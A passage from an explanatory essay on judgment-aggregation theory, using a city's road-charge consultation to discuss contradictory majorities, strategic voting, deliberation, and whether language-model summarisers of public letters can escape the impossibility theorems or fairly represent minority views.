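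For numerical estimates, the corresponding condition is comonotonicity. For any two people, one must give estimates at least as high as the other's on every question. If the number of people is odd, one person is then in the middle on every question, and the medians fit together because they are all that person's estimates. The three experts on GDP don't meet this condition, because Expert 2 gives the lowest output per worker and the highest number of workers.

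Estimates for a road charge would probably fail it too, because residents who imagine a higher daily charge will tend to expect fewer drivers to pay it. But Dietrich and List note that medians are also consistent under a broader form of alignment, in which some estimates rise along the line while others fall. If expected revenue also rose steadily along the line, the three medians would be consistent.

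All of these conditions give up universal domain. A city can't disqualify residents whose opinions don't line up, so it can rely on alignment only if it has evidence that residents' opinions do line up.

### Leaving questions open and reporting degrees of belief

The city could publish only two of its three majority views, since any two are consistent with each other, but this would mislead readers about the third. If readers learn that residents think pollution does serious harm and that a charge would work, they will infer that residents want the charge, when the majority opposes it. If they learn that residents see serious harm but oppose the charge, they will infer that residents think it wouldn't work, when the majority thinks it would. The city could avoid misleading anyone in this way by publishing only one view as the public's position, but its choice of view would still affect how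 people understood the consultation.

The city could also replace yes and no with degrees of belief. If it treats each citizen as certain, acceptance counts as 100% and rejection as 0%, and the averages are 60% for p, 60% for q and 40% for r. These figures are consistent, because two claims can each be 60% likely while only 40% likely to be true together. In general, if every person's probabilities are coherent, so are the averages.

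But the city still has to decide on the charge. If it accepts whatever is more than 50% likely, it accepts p and q and rejects r, the same inconsistent answers it started with. It can avoid this by deciding r without declaring p or q true or false, but then it no longer has the complete set of yes-or-no answers that the theory requires. Dietrich and List note that their theorems on many-valued questions also cover degrees of belief. Averages avoid the impossibility only by violating reinforcement monotonicity, the condition that the group's answer should stay the same when one more person adopts it.

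### Why people can gain by misreporting their views

The main drawback of dropping independence, which may look like the easiest condition to give up, is that people can then sometimes gain by misstating their views.

Dietrich and List say that a person can manipulate a rule on a question if the group's answer differs from their sincere answer and a false report would move it toward theirs. They prove that a rule which accepts every profile prevents such manipulation only if it satisfies both independence and reinforcement monotonicity.

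For yes-or-no questions, there is a short proof that a rule violating independence can be manipulated. If a rule violates independence on r, there are two profiles in which each citizen's view of r is the same, but the city accepts r in one and rejects it in the other. If we turn the first profile into the second by changing one citizen's views at a time, the city's answer on r must flip at some step, even though that citizen changed only their views on other propositions. The city therefore disagreed with that citizen's view of r either before or after the change. A citizen who sincerely held the views reported in that case could get the desired answer on r by reporting the other set.

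Suppose a citizen opposes the charge because she thinks that pollution does serious harm (p) but rejects the claim that a charge would cut traffic (q). The city uses the premise-based procedure, and 99,999 of the people who used to accept everything now doubt that the harm is serious. That leaves p with 500,001 supporters and q with 600,000. If she answers honestly, both claims pass and the city introduces the charge. If she lies and denies p, the vote on p is tied at 500,000 each, p fails for lack of a majority, and the city doesn't introduce the charge, which is the decision she wants.

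With the original numbers, 100,000 people, half of those who share her views, would have to do this together. Under the median rule, she could do it alone. Suppose the tie-break favours the charge. If she reports that she rejects everything, the total for accepting only q falls to 1,399,999, while the totals for accepting everything and for accepting only p both rise to 1,400,001. That breaks the tie, and the city rejects the charge. It also adopts the opposite of her real views on pollution and traffic, but she may not mind if she cares only about the charge.

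| Method | What it gives up | Result in the city | Can misreporting pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premise-based procedure | Independence | Accept p, q and r | Yes, on r |
| Conclusion-based procedure | Completeness | Reject r, no view on p or q | No |
| Threshold above two-thirds | Completeness | No view on anything | No |
| Median rule | Independence | Three-way tie | Yes |
| Majority voting on aligned opinions | Universal domain | Doesn't apply | No |
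| Averaging degrees of belief | Yes-or-no answers | 60%, 60% and 40% | Yes |

People can also manipulate an average more crudely, by exaggerating. Someone who thinks r is 70% likely and expects an average of 40% can report 100% to pull the average toward 70%. Among a million people, one such exaggeration barely moves the average, but 50,000 would raise it by 1.5 percentage points.

A cleverer rule can't remove the problem. Dietrich and List show that, on questions connected like those in the city, no rule can resist manipulation and also satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. Pairwise neutrality requires a rule to treat two competing sets of answers alike. The unanimity rule does resist manipulation on the road charge, but only because it is heavily biased towards rejection. Even that exception disappears if citizens also vote on the link between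 p, q and r. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that only dictatorships then resist manipulation, provided that the rule gives consistent and complete answers for every profile and that every proposition can pass or fail.

People who could manipulate the result may still answer truthfully, either because they know too little about how others will answer or because they care about telling the truth. Their incentives also depend on what they want from the group. Dietrich and List call people outcome-oriented if they care only about the group's conclusion, and reason-oriented if they care only about its judgments on the premises. Under the premise-based procedure, reason-oriented people have no incentive to lie, because the vote on each premise is an ordinary majority vote. So the procedure works as its defenders hope if citizens are reason-oriented, as deliberative democrats expect. Dietrich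 and List treat whether they are as an empirical question and note that economists often assume the opposite.

Some people don't want the group to believe what they believe. Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who accepts that carbon emissions cause global warming but would pay higher taxes if the group accepted it too. With people like this, even a dictatorship doesn't guarantee honest answers, because the dictator may have a reason to lie.

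In their comparison, the conclusion-based procedure is better at encouraging honest voting. It puts only r to the vote, and nobody who wants the group to share their view of r can gain by misstating it. The premise-based procedure gives outcome-oriented opponents of the charge a reason to deny both p and q, since this can only help to defeat it. If all 600,000 opponents do so, p and q get 400,000 votes each and the charge fails, as it would in a direct vote. Dietrich and List prove that the two procedures always reach the same conclusion when everyone is outcome-oriented and votes strategically in this way. But the premise-based vote would falsely record that 60% of the city denies that pollution does serious harm, when 60% believes that it does.

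## How often would the majorities of millions contradict each other?

Every way around the theorems has a drawback, but a city need not accept it if its majorities rarely contradict each other. How often they do depends on how citizens' opinions are distributed.

On the road charge, the majorities contradict each other exactly when more than half the citizens accept p, more than half accept q, and fewer than half accept both. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculated how likely this is if each citizen's judgment set is drawn at random from the four consistent ones, independently of everyone else's.

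### Why a large population is no protection

Suppose the four judgment sets are equally likely. Each citizen then has an even chance of accepting p and, independently, an even chance of accepting q. With an odd number of citizens, p and q each win a majority half the time, and both win a quarter of the time. Only about a quarter of citizens accept r, so it almost never wins a majority in a large city, and the chance of a contradiction approaches 25%. In a group of three the chance is only 9%, because the two people who give p its majority are often the same two who give q its majority, and then r wins as well.

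Real opinion is never balanced so exactly, and a slight imbalance changes the result completely. List's calculations include these cases:

| Chance that a citizen accepts everything / only p / only q / nothing | 3 citizens | 101 citizens | 1,001 citizens | Limit as the group grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 34% | 54% | 100% |
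| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 24% | 19% | 0% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 58% | 74% | 100% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12% | 42% | 26% | 0% |

The limits follow from the law of large numbers. Among a million citizens, the number who accept a proposition typically differs from its expected value by about 500. If each citizen has a 51% chance of accepting p, the expected number is 510,000, and the actual number will practically never fall below half. A large population therefore reproduces the underlying pattern of opinion almost exactly, including any contradiction in it. With the running example's shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, a contradiction is almost certain.

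The pattern need not be rare. If every way of dividing a large city among the four judgment sets were equally likely, one division in eight would produce a contradiction. A quarter of the divisions give majorities to both p and q, and in half of those r lacks a majority. In real cities some divisions are far more likely than others, so one in eight is not an estimate for them.

List's model gives every citizen the same probabilities, although a bus driver and a shopkeeper on the ring road probably lean different ways. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, drop that assumption. In their model, an imaginary adversary picks each citizen's probabilities from a permitted range. The citizens' leanings can be related in any way, as long as the remaining randomness is independent from one citizen to the next. Liu and Xia prove that, under mild conditions, the highest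 chance of a contradiction that the adversary can bring about either is zero, shrinks exponentially as the population grows, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the population, or does not shrink at all. Because of this last case, large groups can still contradict themselves even when the model allows for differences between citizens. The square-root case arises when the conclusion depends on a single premise, so that only an exact tie can cause a contradiction. For a million people, the chance is then roughly one in a thousand. The theorem covers any number of premises, any logical link between premises and conclusion, and any voting thresholds.

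### Policies that depend on many conditions

Suppose the charge also had to be affordable for poorer drivers and cheap to run, and 80% of citizens accepted each of the four conditions. If their views on the four were unrelated, only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would accept them all, so the city would reject the policy even though it had accepted each condition for it by four to one.

If citizens' views on the conditions are unrelated and each condition has equal support, a majority accepts all of them only if support for each exceeds 71% with two conditions, 79% with three, 84% with four and 93% with ten. But the risk of contradiction grows with the number of conditions only if each has majority support. If support for each were evenly balanced, extra conditions would make it more likely that at least one failed to win a majority, and the city would then reject the policy without contradicting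 itself.

It is a strong assumption that a person's views on different conditions are unrelated. If 80% of citizens accept each of four conditions, the share accepting all four could be anywhere from 20%, if different people reject each condition, to 80%, if the same people reject all of them. In the running example, two-thirds of the citizens who accept p also accept q. The contradiction would disappear if more than five-sixths of them did. A contradiction is therefore fairly unlikely in a city where most residents either accept the whole case for the charge or reject all of it. List notes that strong dependence between a person's judgments drastically reduces the probability of a contradiction.

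### If citizens are usually right

One argument suggests that larger groups contradict themselves less. If a yes-or-no question has a true answer, and each citizen independently has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Condorcet proved this, the jury theorem, in the 18th century. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List extend it to any number of connected questions, including numerical ones, where the median takes the place of the majority. They assume that citizens judge independently, are equally reliable, and are competent on every question. As the group grows, its answers then become almost certain to be true, and because true answers can't contradict each other, the chance of a contradiction falls towards zero.

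The optimistic theorem is compatible with the earlier case for the premise-based procedure, in which both premises are true and citizens judge each one with 60% reliability. List proves that the chance of a contradiction approaches 100% in that case, but the theorem doesn't apply there because it also requires competence on r, and those citizens are right about r only 36% of the time. To be competent on r, a citizen equally reliable on both premises would need to be right about each more than 71% of the time. When at least one premise is false, any reliability above 50% is enough to make contradictions vanish, because the majority rejects the false premise.

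Even then, the majority may be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose pollution does serious harm but a charge wouldn't cut traffic, and each citizen again has a 60% chance of judging each premise correctly. A direct vote will almost certainly be right to reject the charge, but only about 36% of citizens will be right about both premises. List, building on work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, shows that the premise-based procedure is always at least as good as the conclusion-based one at reaching the right decision for the right reasons. If only the decision matters and at least one premise is false, the conclusion-based procedure is at least as good.

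Dietrich and List call the assumptions of their optimistic theorem "very unrealistic". Equal reliability is the easiest to relax, since it's enough for citizens to be competent on average. Independence and competence are harder to relax because citizens share evidence, and some of it is misleading. For example, a flawed traffic study might convince 60% of the city that a charge would work when it wouldn't, while 60% correctly believe that pollution does serious harm. If the two views are unrelated, only 36% accept both, so the majorities contradict each other. Adding more citizens who have read the same study makes this more certain.

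Their more realistic theorem treats shared evidence as part of the circumstances in which people judge. It assumes only that citizens tend to be competent, meaning that a reliability of 60%, for example, is at least as likely as one of 40%. Larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy usually levels off below 100%, and their majority judgments are no longer guaranteed to become consistent as the group grows.

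Jury theorems also apply only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a charge would cut traffic is such a question, but it's less clear that whether cleaner air is worth the cost to drivers is one too. The running example avoids this problem only because everybody in it agrees on when a charge is justified. A defender of the theorems could reply that voters are judging which policy best serves the public good, and that they can be right or wrong about that. If that reply fails, whether the majorities are consistent on questions of value depends entirely on how opinions happen to be distributed.

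### Riker, Mackie and the effect of discussion

Political scientists have argued for decades about a related danger, the cyclical majorities that Condorcet discovered. William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that cycles and similar problems make democracy less meaningful. If majorities form a cycle, the winner may depend on the order of the votes, and therefore on whoever sets that order. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2004) that cycles are rare in practice, and he disputed several of the reported examples.

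List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, investigated why cycles might be rare. Majorities can't cycle if the options fit on a line, such as from cheap, dirty energy to expensive, clean energy, and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Riker himself had accepted that debate could give voters such a shared line, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance".

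The evidence came from nine deliberative polls in the United States, Britain and Australia. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups, question panels of experts and policymakers, then answer the original questions again. Each of these polls had between 132 and 343 participants. Together, the polls covered 13 issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the Australian head of state, and participants ranked three to five options on each. For each issue, the researchers found the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line.

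That share rose on average from 51% to 61%. It rose by 14 percentage points on the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 12 points on the three that had received a moderate amount. It did not rise on the three most prominent issues, perhaps because people had already discussed them so much. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. Participants who knew more at the end of the weekend moved further towards a common line (15 points) than those who knew less (5 points).

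Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, so people didn't simply come to agree. An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that discussion itself was responsible. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing before the town's airport and half discussed it afterwards, and in both groups the rise on revenue sharing came largely or entirely during that discussion.

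These findings support Mackie more than Riker, although List and colleagues say the literature as a whole has not yet conceded that cycles are rare. In all 13 cases, one option beat or tied every other in head-to-head majority votes both before and after discussion, so there was no cycle among the leading options for discussion to remove. That discussion protects against such cycles is inferred from simulations, in which an unbeaten option appeared more often when rankings were closer to a common line.

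How much of this carries over to a city with linked judgments is uncertain, partly because people who type comments into a government website have not spent a weekend questioning experts. According to List, the alignment that keeps majority judgments consistent is similar in spirit to single-peakedness but not equivalent to it. Residents could all place a road charge, a parking levy and doing nothing on one line from strict to lenient, and still divide over p, q and r as in the running example. Discussion could even create a contradiction if it raised support for each of p and q from 45% to 60% while only 40% accepted the two together. Majorities that had consistently rejected everything would then contradict each other.

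Theory also gives a reason to expect contradictory judgments more often than cycles. List considers groups whose members are only slightly better than chance at finding the truth. For rankings, if each person is a little more likely to put the correct option first than any other option, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as the group grows. For judgments, if both premises are true and people are only modestly reliable on each, the probability of a contradiction rises to 100% as the group grows. Even if Mackie is right about cycles, a city could still face contradictory majorities on a road charge.

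### Contradictions on record

The best-documented real cases come from the US Supreme Court. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, legal scholars have identified scores of discursive dilemmas among its decisions. Many differ from the road charge example because either of two reasons would be enough to justify the decision. If 300,000 citizens want a charge only because of pollution, 300,000 want it only because of congestion, and 400,000 accept neither reason, then 60% support the charge, but 70% reject the pollution reason and 70% reject the congestion reason. List shows that his results also apply to this kind of case, with acceptance and rejection swapped.

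Each time the Supreme Court faced such a dilemma, the outcome that most judges preferred stood. Other courts later had trouble following the decision because no set of reasons had majority support. These cases prove that the problem occurs in practice, but they can't show how common it would be among a million citizens. They involve only nine judges, and scholars found them by searching decisions without a majority opinion, where dilemmas are most likely.

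There is less evidence for large electorates. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three related environmental propositions on the California ballot in 1990. Voters as a whole accepted two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the voters sampled had chosen that combination. An even spread across the eight possible combinations would have given it 12.5%. Nobody voted on a conclusion that depended on all three propositions, so this was not quite a discursive dilemma. If the ballot had also asked voters to approve the winning combination as a package, they would presumably have rejected it.

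Liu and Xia attribute the shortage of evidence to a lack of data, since many classic applications, such as court cases, are infrequent and sensitive. To count contradictions directly, researchers would need each person's answers to all the linked questions. Separate percentages for p and q are not enough, because if each has 60% support, support for the charge could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

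## Do the theorems bind a language model that reads free text?

A letter to the council often covers several linked questions, so a summariser has better material for finding contradictory majorities than a pollster who asks one question at a time. But the theorems concern yes-or-no judgments, and a summariser turns letters into a paragraph, so it isn't obvious that the theorems apply to summarisers.

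### Four steps from letters to a paragraph

A summariser's work divides into four steps, even if the software runs them together.

| Step | What the summariser does with letters about the road charge | Where the theory comes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | Finds the claims p, q and r in the letters | Fixes the agenda, whose logical links determine which rules are possible |
| Recording | Marks each resident as accepting, rejecting or not addressing each claim | Produces the profile; universal domain requires the next step to cope with any consistent one |
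| Combination | Turns a million records into one result | This is the aggregation rule, which the impossibility theorems constrain |
| Drafting | Puts the result into words | No theorem applies, but the wording can turn a percentage into a verdict |

Lazar and Manuali (2024), who ask whether language models can support democratic deliberation, distinguish similar tasks: summarising content, aggregating opinion over the summaries, and predicting voters' preferences over choices they haven't seen. Prediction is part of recording, because it fills in views a person never expressed.

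A chatbot asked to summarise all the letters may do so in one pass, without keeping a list of who accepts what. Outsiders then can't check the individual steps, but they can still compare residents' views with the summary, which is all the theorems require.

### Why a more intelligent model faces the same limits

Dietrich and List point out that an aggregation rule can be any function from individual inputs to a collective output, including the informal process by which a group of animals settles on a direction of travel. The theorems assume nothing about how the function works inside, so it could be a language model.

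List and Pettit's theorem constrains a summariser even if its output also depends on the tone, length and order of the letters. Suppose the council offers residents four standard letters, one for each consistent position on the charge, and every resident signs one. The council feeds them to the summariser in a fixed order of residents. Only the choice of letter now varies, so the summariser's answers on p, q and r depend only on the profile of judgments, and the theorem applies in full. A summariser that met all the theorem's conditions on free text would also meet them in this special case, which is impossible.

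A better model will recognise sarcasm, notice that two majorities clash with a third, and explain the clash clearly. It may also choose more wisely which condition to give up. But it still has only four consistent positions to choose from, and each goes against a majority on at least one question.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same letters can produce different summaries. If we hold the random choices fixed, each run is an ordinary function and the theorems constrain it. Over many runs, the summariser is a lottery over functions. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) describes one such lottery, the uniform random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and returns that voter's favourite option. A city could use the same method for judgments, by drawing one resident at random and adopting all of that person's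 views. The result would always be consistent and complete, and every resident would have the same chance of being drawn. The city would accept p with probability 60%, q with 60% and r with 40%, matching the share of residents who support each. In terms of probabilities, this lottery satisfies all of List and Pettit's conditions, which no single function can do.

However, the council publishes only one summary, and a single resident has decided everything in it. Most of the city believes that pollution does serious harm, but there is a 40% chance that the summary would deny it. There is also no reason to expect a model's random variation to follow these odds. And if an official can rerun the summariser until it gives an answer they like, the odds no longer matter.

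### What free text changes

The theorems take the agenda as given, but a summariser has to build one from the letters, so the hard choice becomes which questions to extract rather than how to combine people's judgments on them. If the summariser extracts only the question of whether to introduce the charge, it follows the conclusion-based procedure, even though nobody has openly chosen that procedure.

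People who write letters also leave questions unanswered. Suppose the 200,000 residents who reject everything write only "No to the charge". Of the 800,000 who mention pollution, 600,000 think it does serious harm, so support for p appears to be 75% instead of 60%. Support for q rises in the same way, while support for the charge stays at 40%. The summariser can leave the gaps, which exaggerates support for both premises, or guess the missing answers, which attributes to residents views they didn't state.

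The impossibility still holds when people leave some questions unanswered. *Liquid Democracy* (2016) restates conditions such as anonymity and unanimity for people who abstain on some questions, so the theory can describe incomplete letters. A rule that accepts incomplete letters must also work for a city where everyone answers every question, and the original proof applies to that case.

Letting the summary leave questions open helps more, but it has the same drawback as high voting thresholds. If the summary must treat residents equally and accept whatever follows from its other claims, it again requires unanimity. *Group communication and the transformation of judgments* (List 2011) draws on a general result of this kind for methods that judge each proposition separately and by the same criterion.

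Reporting percentages is a better way to avoid incoherence, because shares of 60%, 60% and 40% don't contradict each other. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) gives a principled reason to use them, in a theorem about rules that combine people's probabilities into collective ones. For suitable agendas, if the collective probability of each claim depends only on individual probabilities for that claim, and the rule respects unanimity, then the rule must be a weighted average. When every person is certain one way or the other and all have equal weight, that average is the share who accept the claim.

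### Describing opinion and speaking for the public

The contradiction appears when the text moves from what shares of residents think to what "the public" thinks. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes three meanings such phrases can have. An aggregate attitude is a summary of individual attitudes, such as a majority opinion in a poll. A common attitude is one that every member holds, with a shared awareness that the others hold it too. A corporate attitude belongs to a group that acts as an agent in its own right, such as a company or a court.

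Only an agent has to be consistent, and a sample of poll respondents is not an agent, so List is not surprised when its majority opinions contradict each other. List also doubts that a premise-based procedure produces aggregate attitudes. Its results may be better understood as corrections of those attitudes, or as views that the group could rationally adopt if it acted as an agent.

Three short summaries of the million letters show what difference this makes. The first is descriptive:

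> Of the million residents who wrote to us, 60% think traffic pollution does serious harm and 60% think a road charge would cut traffic. Only 40% hold both views, and these are the residents who want the charge.

The summary is true and consistent. Its last sentence is essential because a reader who saw only the two 60% figures might assume they referred to the same people. The summary does not attribute a position to the city as a whole, so officials who want a decision will have to make and defend one themselves.

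A premise-led summary might be:

> Residents agree that traffic pollution does serious harm and that a road charge would cut traffic. The public therefore backs a charge.

The opening sentence reports two real majorities, but the word "agree" obscures that they consist of different people. The second sentence is false as a description of opinion, since 600,000 of the million residents oppose the charge. One could defend it only as a statement of the city's position as a collective body, because a city that adopts the majority view on each reason commits itself to the charge. But nobody asked residents whether the city should form its position that way.

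A conclusion-led summary is harder to fault:

> The public rejects a road charge. Opponents mostly doubt that it would cut traffic, and most also doubt that pollution does serious harm.

A majority does reject the charge. Of the 600,000 opponents, 400,000 doubt that it would cut traffic and 400,000 doubt the harm, so the second sentence is accurate too. Yet a reader will probably conclude that most residents doubt each claim, when 60% accept it, because the summary gives the verdict of all residents but only the opponents' reasons. If an editor shortened it to "the public thinks a charge wouldn't work", it would be false.

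Participants' ratings may not reveal these differences. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people rated summaries for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and policy approval. None of these ratings directly measures whether a summary's claims about linked questions are consistent with each other.

In *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2022) argues that phrases like "the group believes" are so ambiguous that we should stop using them. In one example, 100 inspectors watch 100 safety tests on a batch of pencil sharpeners. Each inspector doubts the result of a different test, so none of them believes that the batch is safe, although 99 of the 100 accept each result. Pettigrew thinks the group nevertheless believes that the batch is safe, because we are interested in its view of the tests. But if someone claims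 that Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was evil, we want to know how many Russians thought so, and their reasons don't matter.

A transport planner may legitimately want residents' collective evidence about traffic, while a mayor facing an election may legitimately want to know how many people oppose the road charge. "The public supports a charge" is true on the planner's reading and false on the mayor's, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which one the writer meant. Pettigrew argues that such ambiguity can mislead even when the speaker is honest and the listener reasons well.

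### Is it a fault to read the whole letter?

A model that reads whole letters has no particular reason to treat p, q and r separately, and using a resident's view on one to interpret her view on another is often just good reading. If she writes that drivers would go around any charging zone, the model can infer that she opposes the charge, and it still records her own view on r. Independence fails only when a change in residents' views on p or q changes the city's answer on r, even though nobody's view on r has changed.

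In the variant of the city where 400,000 residents accept everything and the other 600,000 reject everything, the same people want the charge as in the original city. An attentive reader would describe the two cities differently, because most people in the original worry about pollution and most in the variant don't, and might well recommend different policies too. An ordinary instruction to summarise the letters doesn't prevent this, so a model that reads each letter as a whole violates independence by design.

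List's theorem on the transformation of judgments is a reason to think that this is right. It is about discussion, which List models as a function from the judgment sets people hold beforehand to the ones they hold afterwards. The theorem has five conditions:

1. The discussion can start from any combination of consistent and complete judgment sets.
2. Everyone ends with a consistent and complete judgment set.
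3. If everyone agrees on everything beforehand, they still do afterwards.
4. Each person's initial views make a difference to that person's final views in at least one case.
5. Each person's final judgment on a proposition depends only on what people initially thought about that proposition, and the pattern is the same for every proposition.

Only one process meets all five, and in that process nobody ever changes their mind. The proof considers one resident at a time. Her final views depend on everyone's initial views, so the discussion acts as an aggregation rule for her. That rule meets the conditions that only dictatorships satisfy, so her final views always match the initial views of one fixed person. That person must be her, because otherwise her own initial views would never make a difference, which the fourth condition rules out.

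For the road charge, the theorem depends on requiring the same pattern for every proposition. Without that requirement, oligarchies are possible as well as dictatorships, and residents could change their minds, but only from acceptance to rejection. If residents also discuss whether the charge follows from p and q, the theorem holds without the requirement.

List concludes that the fifth condition is the one to relax. People who discuss a road charge productively have to revise connected beliefs together, much as scientists can't test one hypothesis in isolation from the rest of a theory. A resident who hears good evidence that charging works should reconsider her views of both traffic and the charge. A summariser reconciling a million letters has formally the same task as a resident who has listened to everyone, so it would be odd to require it to consider each claim in isolation.

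But unlike the resident, who changes her own mind, the summariser changes the recorded positions of people who may never see its work. In one of List's models of discussion, a group first identifies which positions are reasonable, and each person then moves to the nearest of these. Suppose residents come to regard "accept only q" as unreasonable. The 200,000 people who hold that view would move to rejecting everything, because that changes their answer on one proposition and either of the other two positions would change it on two. Support for q would fall to 400,000, and the majorities would accept p, reject q and reject the charge, which is consistent. If residents did this themselves after hearing each other's arguments, the city would have a coherent view that its people really held. A summariser could get the same result by recording 200,000 people as doubting that a charge would work,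 when they had written that it would.

Under holism, as in voting, people can also gain by misreporting their views. List describes a dilemma between minds that never change and a process open to strategic manipulation, including by whoever chooses the agenda. Discussion beforehand doesn't guarantee a better result either. Siebe (2024), in *The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation*, presents two models in which discussion makes individuals more competent but the group less competent, and argues that one can't choose a form of discussion without considering how the group will combine its judgments afterwards.

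### Writing a new statement instead of choosing one

Some researchers think that free text changes the problem more deeply. Classical social choice starts from a fixed list of options, whereas a language model can write new ones. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) gives the example of the Brexit referendum, in which British voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union, even if something in between would have had much more support. A model could draft such an option and predict what people would think of it. In *Social Choice with Text* (2026), Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues propose a research agenda for computational social choice, built on opportunities to use text-processing algorithms in collective decision-making methods.

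Suppose the summariser drafts a new statement about the road charge: "The city should try the charge for six months and keep it only if traffic falls." The 400,000 supporters of the charge might accept a trial. So might the 200,000 who worry about pollution but doubt that charging works, since a trial would test whether it does. If both groups accepted, a proposal that nobody had made would have 60% support, and the city would know what to do next.

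That is progress, but it doesn't remove the contradiction. Majorities still accept p and q and reject a permanent charge. The trial only adds a proposition to the agenda, and adding propositions never makes an inconsistent set consistent. It helps because the city can act on the trial without settling r yet. In six months the city will face r again, along with a new question about how far traffic has to fall.

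A less useful draft could win even more support. Almost everyone, including people who disagree about the charge, could accept that "the city should deal with traffic in a way that is effective and fair". The statement contradicts none of their views because it leaves their disagreements unsettled. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, warns that diverse groups agree more easily on anodyne or abstract statements than on concrete ones. Methods that select only for agreement may therefore favour statements too bland to be the basis of, for example, a peace agreement. For a similar reason, the scoring guide in *Agora* (2026), a project that uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus, separates quality from popularity. It gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may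 be popular but score badly.

A model can write endless drafts, but the problem of choosing one remains. If residents rank three or more drafts, Arrow's theorem applies to the rankings. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that 30% of participants should be able to block a statement if they all prefer about 70% of the alternatives to it. When the alternatives are endless, that has to mean 70% of what the model tends to write, so the model's tendencies partly determine who can block what. Chooi and colleagues accept that this distribution of likely statements needs to be chosen carefully, so that voters broadly find it acceptable.

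Requiring consensus makes matters worse in theory. List shows that if discussion must always end in complete agreement, while still treating propositions separately and meeting the consistency conditions, everyone has to adopt the views of one fixed person. List calls this ironic because people often propose consensus as the solution to the aggregation problem.

The peacebuilding study recommends that participants hold a final vote on any statement a model generates. Such a vote would protect residents from a compromise they support only in the model's predictions. But residents would vote on one statement at a time, so they could approve the trial and then reject the money to pay for it.

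## Do models weigh citizens equally and report disagreement faithfully?

A final vote lets residents reject a bad statement, but it doesn't show whether the summariser gave their letters equal weight. Anonymity requires equal weight, and researchers can test a language model for it. The summary shouldn't change when the same letters arrive in a different order, and an opinion shouldn't count for more because its author writes elegantly or at length, uses a standard dialect or sends it five times.

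Anonymity in judgment aggregation is about judgments, so testing a summariser for it means swapping two people's opinions while each keeps their own way of writing. Suppose a summariser gives double weight to every well-written letter, whoever sends it. If the bus driver and the professor swap whole letters, nothing changes, so the summariser looks anonymous. But if they swap only their opinions, the professor's new opinion gets the extra weight and the summary may change. If the 400,000 supporters of the road charge wrote better letters than its opponents, this double weighting would make support appear to be 57% instead of 40%.

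Anonymity does not guarantee that a summary mentions minorities. Majority voting is anonymous but ignores the losing side. Suppose 2,000 disabled residents write that they can't use the buses and would have to pay the charge every day. A summariser that leaves out any point made by fewer than 1% of residents would omit their objection, and one that gives every distinct objection a sentence would include it, but both are anonymous because they treat everybody alike. A summariser that gives disabled residents' letters extra weight is not anonymous, although many people would think it fair. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) raises this problem for public control of AI systems, where the people a system affects more may deserve more consideration than anonymity allows.

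### How well summaries cover minority opinions

The main evidence on coverage comes from DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. It contains 3,000 written opinions, collected from 300 people in the United States for each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, rated one summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with a second. They judged how well the summary reflected their view (its representativeness), how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

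To test more summaries than people could read, the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They used it to score 18 language models' summaries of 10 to 300 opinions. Average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores rose with the number of opinions up to about 100, then levelled off.

Some levelling off is natural, because 100 randomly chosen people already hold most of the common opinions, and reading 200 more letters adds little for the average person. It is more worrying for rare opinions, because a view that one resident in a thousand holds has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 random letters. If a model makes little use of letters beyond the first 100, collecting a million won't help the people who hold that view.

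The researchers used software to find texts whose meaning was unusual compared with similar texts, and counted roughly the most unusual tenth as minority opinions. Across the ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower on representativeness than the rest. Randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 lower, so the minority gap was about 34 times as large. Every model showed a minority gap, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040.

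The ratio makes the gap sound bigger than it is because the smaller number, 0.001, is so close to zero. One point on the original five-point rating is worth 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale, so 0.036 is slightly less than a third of a point. The gap reached 0.08 in a separate test with 1,000 opinions on US tariffs, where people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them scored lower than everyone else. For opinions on how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

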